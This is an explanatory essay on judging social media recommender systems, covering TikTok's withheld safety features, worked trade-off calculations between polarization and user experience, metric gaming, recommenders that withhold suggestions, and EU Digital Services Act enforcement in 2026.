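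A holdout group can also deprive people of protection. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, describes a confidential TikTok document obtained by Bloomberg. TikTok had changed its algorithm to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld the change from a control group of about 10% of users. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, puts the group at about 15 million Americans and says it was meant to measure engagement.

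A group that large is rarely necessary. If nearly everyone else serves as the comparison, a group of about 78,000 people gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations. Studying rare harms takes more people, but a company that expects a change to prevent serious harm shouldn't withhold it from anyone for long. It can release the change to randomly chosen groups a few days apart, which still allows a short comparison. It can also set a level of harm at which the test ends early.

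Deceiving people who ask for protection is worse. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) covers a lawsuit in which New York alleges that TikTok gave thousands of users safety tools that didn't work. One tool, Algo Refresh, was supposed to reset a person's recommendations. If this is true, those users had plainly told TikTok what they wanted, and the company used their requests to select them for an experiment.

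### How much is a calmer feed worth?

Limits don't remove every trade-off. Add News lowered polarization by 0.044 SD and lowered reported experience by 0.068 SD. If w is the number of units of experience that one unit of polarization is worth, then:

net benefit = 0.044 × w − 0.068

This is positive only if w is more than 0.068/0.044, or about 1.55. An evaluator who weights the two outcomes equally would keep the old feed, but one who gives polarization twice as much weight would adopt Add News.

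The threshold is only approximate. If the true effect on polarization is half the estimate, the threshold doubles to 3.1. The threshold also depends on the units. The published results suggest that the polarization index has an SD of about 0.6. If so, Add News lowered polarization by 0.073 true SDs and the threshold falls to 0.93, provided that the experience index doesn't have the same problem.

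Another alternative to the old feed is Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic. It lowered polarization by 0.042 SD and experience by 0.016 SD, so it beats the old feed whenever w, the weight on polarization relative to experience, is above 0.38. Add News lowered polarization by a further 0.002 SD but experience by a further 0.052 SD, so it is the better of the two only if w is above 26. The estimates are too noisy to take 26 literally, but people who disagree about whether w is 1 or 5 can still agree on Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic. Evaluators should check whether any plausible weight would change the decision before arguing about which weight is right.

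### Who may set the weight

If the weight does matter, someone has to choose it. The platform knows the most about the effects and has to run the system, but it has a stake in the choice. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* notes that platforms may hesitate to use alternative algorithms that threaten their business model.

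Users have a strong claim to decide how much their own experience should count, since they bear the loss when it gets worse. Their claim to decide how much polarization should count is weaker, because hostility also affects the people it is aimed at. Few people use feed controls, so most would get the platform's default weights.

The public could choose the weight through a survey or a citizens' panel, but the result depends on how the organizers combine the answers. Suppose three people choose weights of 1, 1 and 4. The average is 2, which favours Add News over the old feed, but two of the three would vote against Add News. A majority might also favour a weight that suits its own politics.

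Regulators are better suited to setting limits than to deciding how much weight each measure gets. A limit on harm to children, for example, protects people whatever the platform's goals are, but a government that decides how warmly citizens should feel toward its opponents is steering opinion. A sensible division of responsibility would have regulators limit serious harms, platforms publish their default weights, and users choose among rankings that respect the limits.

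### When a measure becomes a target

Even a well-chosen measure can become unreliable once a platform optimizes it. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between people rather than passive viewing. Facebook gave a post one point for a like and 30 for a significant comment.

In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that, according to internal Facebook documents, publishers and political parties had changed what they posted after finding that angry posts drew comments. One Polish party's team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. The team had no control group, but Facebook's data scientists also warned of unhealthy effects on politics and news.

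Suppose 100 posts a day drew long discussions before the ranking changed, 80 of them friendly and 20 of them quarrels. After people adapt to the new ranking, there are 90 friendly discussions and 110 quarrels. The measure has doubled, but the friendly share has fallen from 80% to 45%. Comments had been a fair sign of a good conversation partly because fewer people were writing posts to provoke comments.

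Platforms could game both surveys and quizzes. They could raise quiz scores by promoting the facts in the quiz, or raise survey scores by avoiding videos that people rate harshly but learn from. One defence is to keep at least one measure out of both training and ranking, and to change the questions regularly. Another is to keep the methods secret, although outsiders then can't check them for mistakes. European Commission officials kept their methods for testing TikTok secret so that platforms couldn't game them, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*.

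### Checking that a short-run measure still works

Teams can't wait two years before every launch, so they need short-run measures that predict long-run outcomes. A correlation across people isn't enough, because loyal users come back whatever the ranking does. The evaluator needs a set of past experiments, with the early effect and the later effect of each. For example:

| Change to the ranking | Survey score after two weeks | Retention after a year |
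|---|---|---|
| Fewer repeated videos | +2% | +0.2% |
| More posts from friends | +1% | +0.1% |
| More adverts | −1% | −0.1% |
| Ranking by predicted survey answers | +3% | 0.0% |

In the first three experiments, each 1% change in the survey score went with a 0.1% change in retention. At that rate, retention should have risen 0.3% in the fourth, but it did not rise. The survey score may have stopped predicting retention because the platform had begun to optimize for the score. One failed prediction could be chance, so the evaluator should keep adding experiments and compare those from before and after the platform added the score to its ranking formula.

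The set should include changes that the team rejected. If it contains only launched changes, all of them raised the short-run measure, and the evaluator can't tell whether changes that lowered that measure would have done better in the long run. To follow a rejected change for a year, the team has to leave a small group of users on it, which is acceptable only if the change is unlikely to do serious harm.

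### When to recommend nothing

A recommender doesn't have to recommend something every time. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* proposes that a system suggesting places to visit should make no suggestion when none is expected to make the user better off. The paper offers two criteria based on net utility, which is the benefit of the visit minus the cost of the journey.

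Under Positive Utility Probability, the system suggests a place only if the probability that its net utility is at least zero reaches a threshold α. Suppose the system estimates that a museum visit has a benefit of 6 and a travel cost of 5, with an SD of 2 for the net utility. The probability is 69%, so the system suggests the museum if α is 0.6. If a longer journey raised the travel cost to 7, the probability would be 31% and the system would not suggest it.

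Under Regret Minimization, the system suggests a place only if the expected regret is below a limit:

regret = net utility of the best available activity − net utility of the suggested one

Both criteria can misjudge what a suggestion is worth. A museum visit with a net utility of 1 can pass the first criterion even if the user would otherwise have found a café worth 3. The researchers say the second criterion compares the suggestion with what users would have chosen for themselves, but their formula compares it with the best activity available. If the best activity is worth 7, the suggestion 5 and the user's own choice 2, the regret is 2 even though the suggestion would leave the user 3 better off.

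A stricter criterion improves the suggestions that remain but leaves users to their own choices more often. Suppose those choices are worth 2 on average:

- With no criterion, the system always makes a suggestion, worth 3 on average.
- With a moderate one, it makes a suggestion half the time, worth 5. The overall average is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5.
- With a very strict one, it makes a suggestion 10% of the time, worth 6. The overall average is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4.

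The researchers tested their proposal on 250 simulated travellers in an invented city. The recommenders learned from feedback for 59 days, and the results are for day 60, averaged over five runs.

| System | Average net utility | Trips with negative net utility | Times it made no suggestion | People worse off than with no recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% | |
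| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 39.7% |
| Positive Utility Probability (α = 0.6) | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% | 32.2% |
| Regret Minimization | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% | 27.8% |

Both criteria clearly helped, though less than the paper's text suggests. The researchers write that the criteria closed about two-thirds of the gap between the ordinary recommender and the one with perfect knowledge, but the figures imply about half. They also write that the criteria cut the share of people harmed by roughly 30%, but the figures imply about a fifth. They prove that, under their assumptions, a single level of strictness is best, but the simulation of the first criterion had two peaks, at α = 0.3 and α = 0.6, which may be noise from using only five runs.

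A real system may lack the information to judge when to withhold a recommendation. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), among the hundred films MovieLens ranked highest for each user, its predictions barely separated those the user would like from those they wouldn't. The user's own guess about a film predicted their later rating better than all the system's signals combined, and adding it to those signals cut the prediction error by a quarter. When its predictions are uncertain, a system could therefore ask users how much they expect to like an item, although most MovieLens users ignored such questions.

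People also react differently when a system withholds advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that an AI adviser that gave advice selectively kept people who considered themselves experts willing to use it, but reduced engagement among everyone else. People who don't consider themselves experts may need good recommendations most, so an evaluator should check whether they stop using a recommender that sometimes withholds them.

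### What the Digital Services Act requires

In the European Union, outsiders can demand some of the evidence about a platform's recommenders, though they can't choose its decision rule. The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including those from recommenders, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. According to the law firm Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, two of the act's four categories of systemic risk concern addictive behaviour. The platforms must also publish their assessments and offer a version of each recommender that doesn't profile the user.

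Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study these risks or the measures against them. The Commission's detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, mention the results of experiments on new features as data they can request. Researchers could therefore ask for the results of a holdout test, but the article doesn't require a platform to run one. If a request would expose trade secrets, the platform can seek changes to it.

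The assessments often omit the information an evaluator most needs. A coalition of civil society groups that reviewed the first published round in 2025 found that they focused on harmful posts by users and gave little evidence on platform design or on whether safeguards worked. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that TikTok's assessment disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. A platform could report both figures from its ordinary usage records.

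### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission issued that finding in February. It concerned endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications as well as the recommender. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) covers similar findings against Meta from July.

The case most directly about ranking came on November 6. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* objects that the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told reporters, including Martin, that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The regulators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because the alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds of similar ones. A survey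 about single videos could easily miss that harm, so an evaluator would need to measure how much of each person's viewing goes to one theme. TikTok did this when it reviewed the teenager's account and found that 73% of more than 7,500 videos concerned sadness or personal struggles.

Investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They said they didn't need the exact algorithm. This evidence can show what the feed does and what the company knew, but estimating how much the feed worsens people's mental health would take an experiment or a very careful comparison.

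The findings are preliminary, and TikTok calls them "fundamentally inaccurate". If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want, not on signals such as viewing time. Its proposed KIDS Act would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement when recommending content to children. The word "solely" makes this rule weak, because ranking formulas already contain many other terms. A platform could comply by adding another term with a tiny weight, unless the law also required evidence that the change had an effect.

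Enforcement is also slow. The law firm Slaughter and May dates the start of the TikTok investigation to February 2024, so the findings on the recommender took more than two and a half years. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, blames a process that relies on platforms' own reports and requires regulators to prove a breach without clear standards. She wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet.

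### Do citizens have a claim on what a platform optimizes?

Naudts, Helberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Right to Constructive Optimization*, go further than the act. They argue that the largest platforms perform a public function, so people have a claim, as democratic citizens as well as consumers, on the goals of those platforms' recommenders. Drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, they say recommenders should promote self-determination and self-development.

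Continued use of a platform doesn't prove that users accept what it optimizes. Many of the students who wanted payment to quit TikTok on their own would have paid for everyone to quit. One person's feed can also affect how they treat others, who never agreed to its ranking.

One objection is that self-development is too vague to enforce. Ruth could say the cooking videos developed her talent for pastry, while a regulator could say they took up her Saturdays. Making the idea precise means choosing a measure, and platforms would then learn to satisfy that measure without necessarily helping users develop.

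Critics can also object that giving the state power over what feeds promote gives it power over speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. The Court did not decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, so a platform that ranks purely by engagement may have a weaker claim to it.

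A narrower right would entitle users to know the primary outcome, the limits and the results of any holdout test, and to switch to a ranking with a different goal. Regulators could enforce it without deciding what a good life contains. But it would do little for people who never change their settings, or for those harmed by what someone else's feed encourages.
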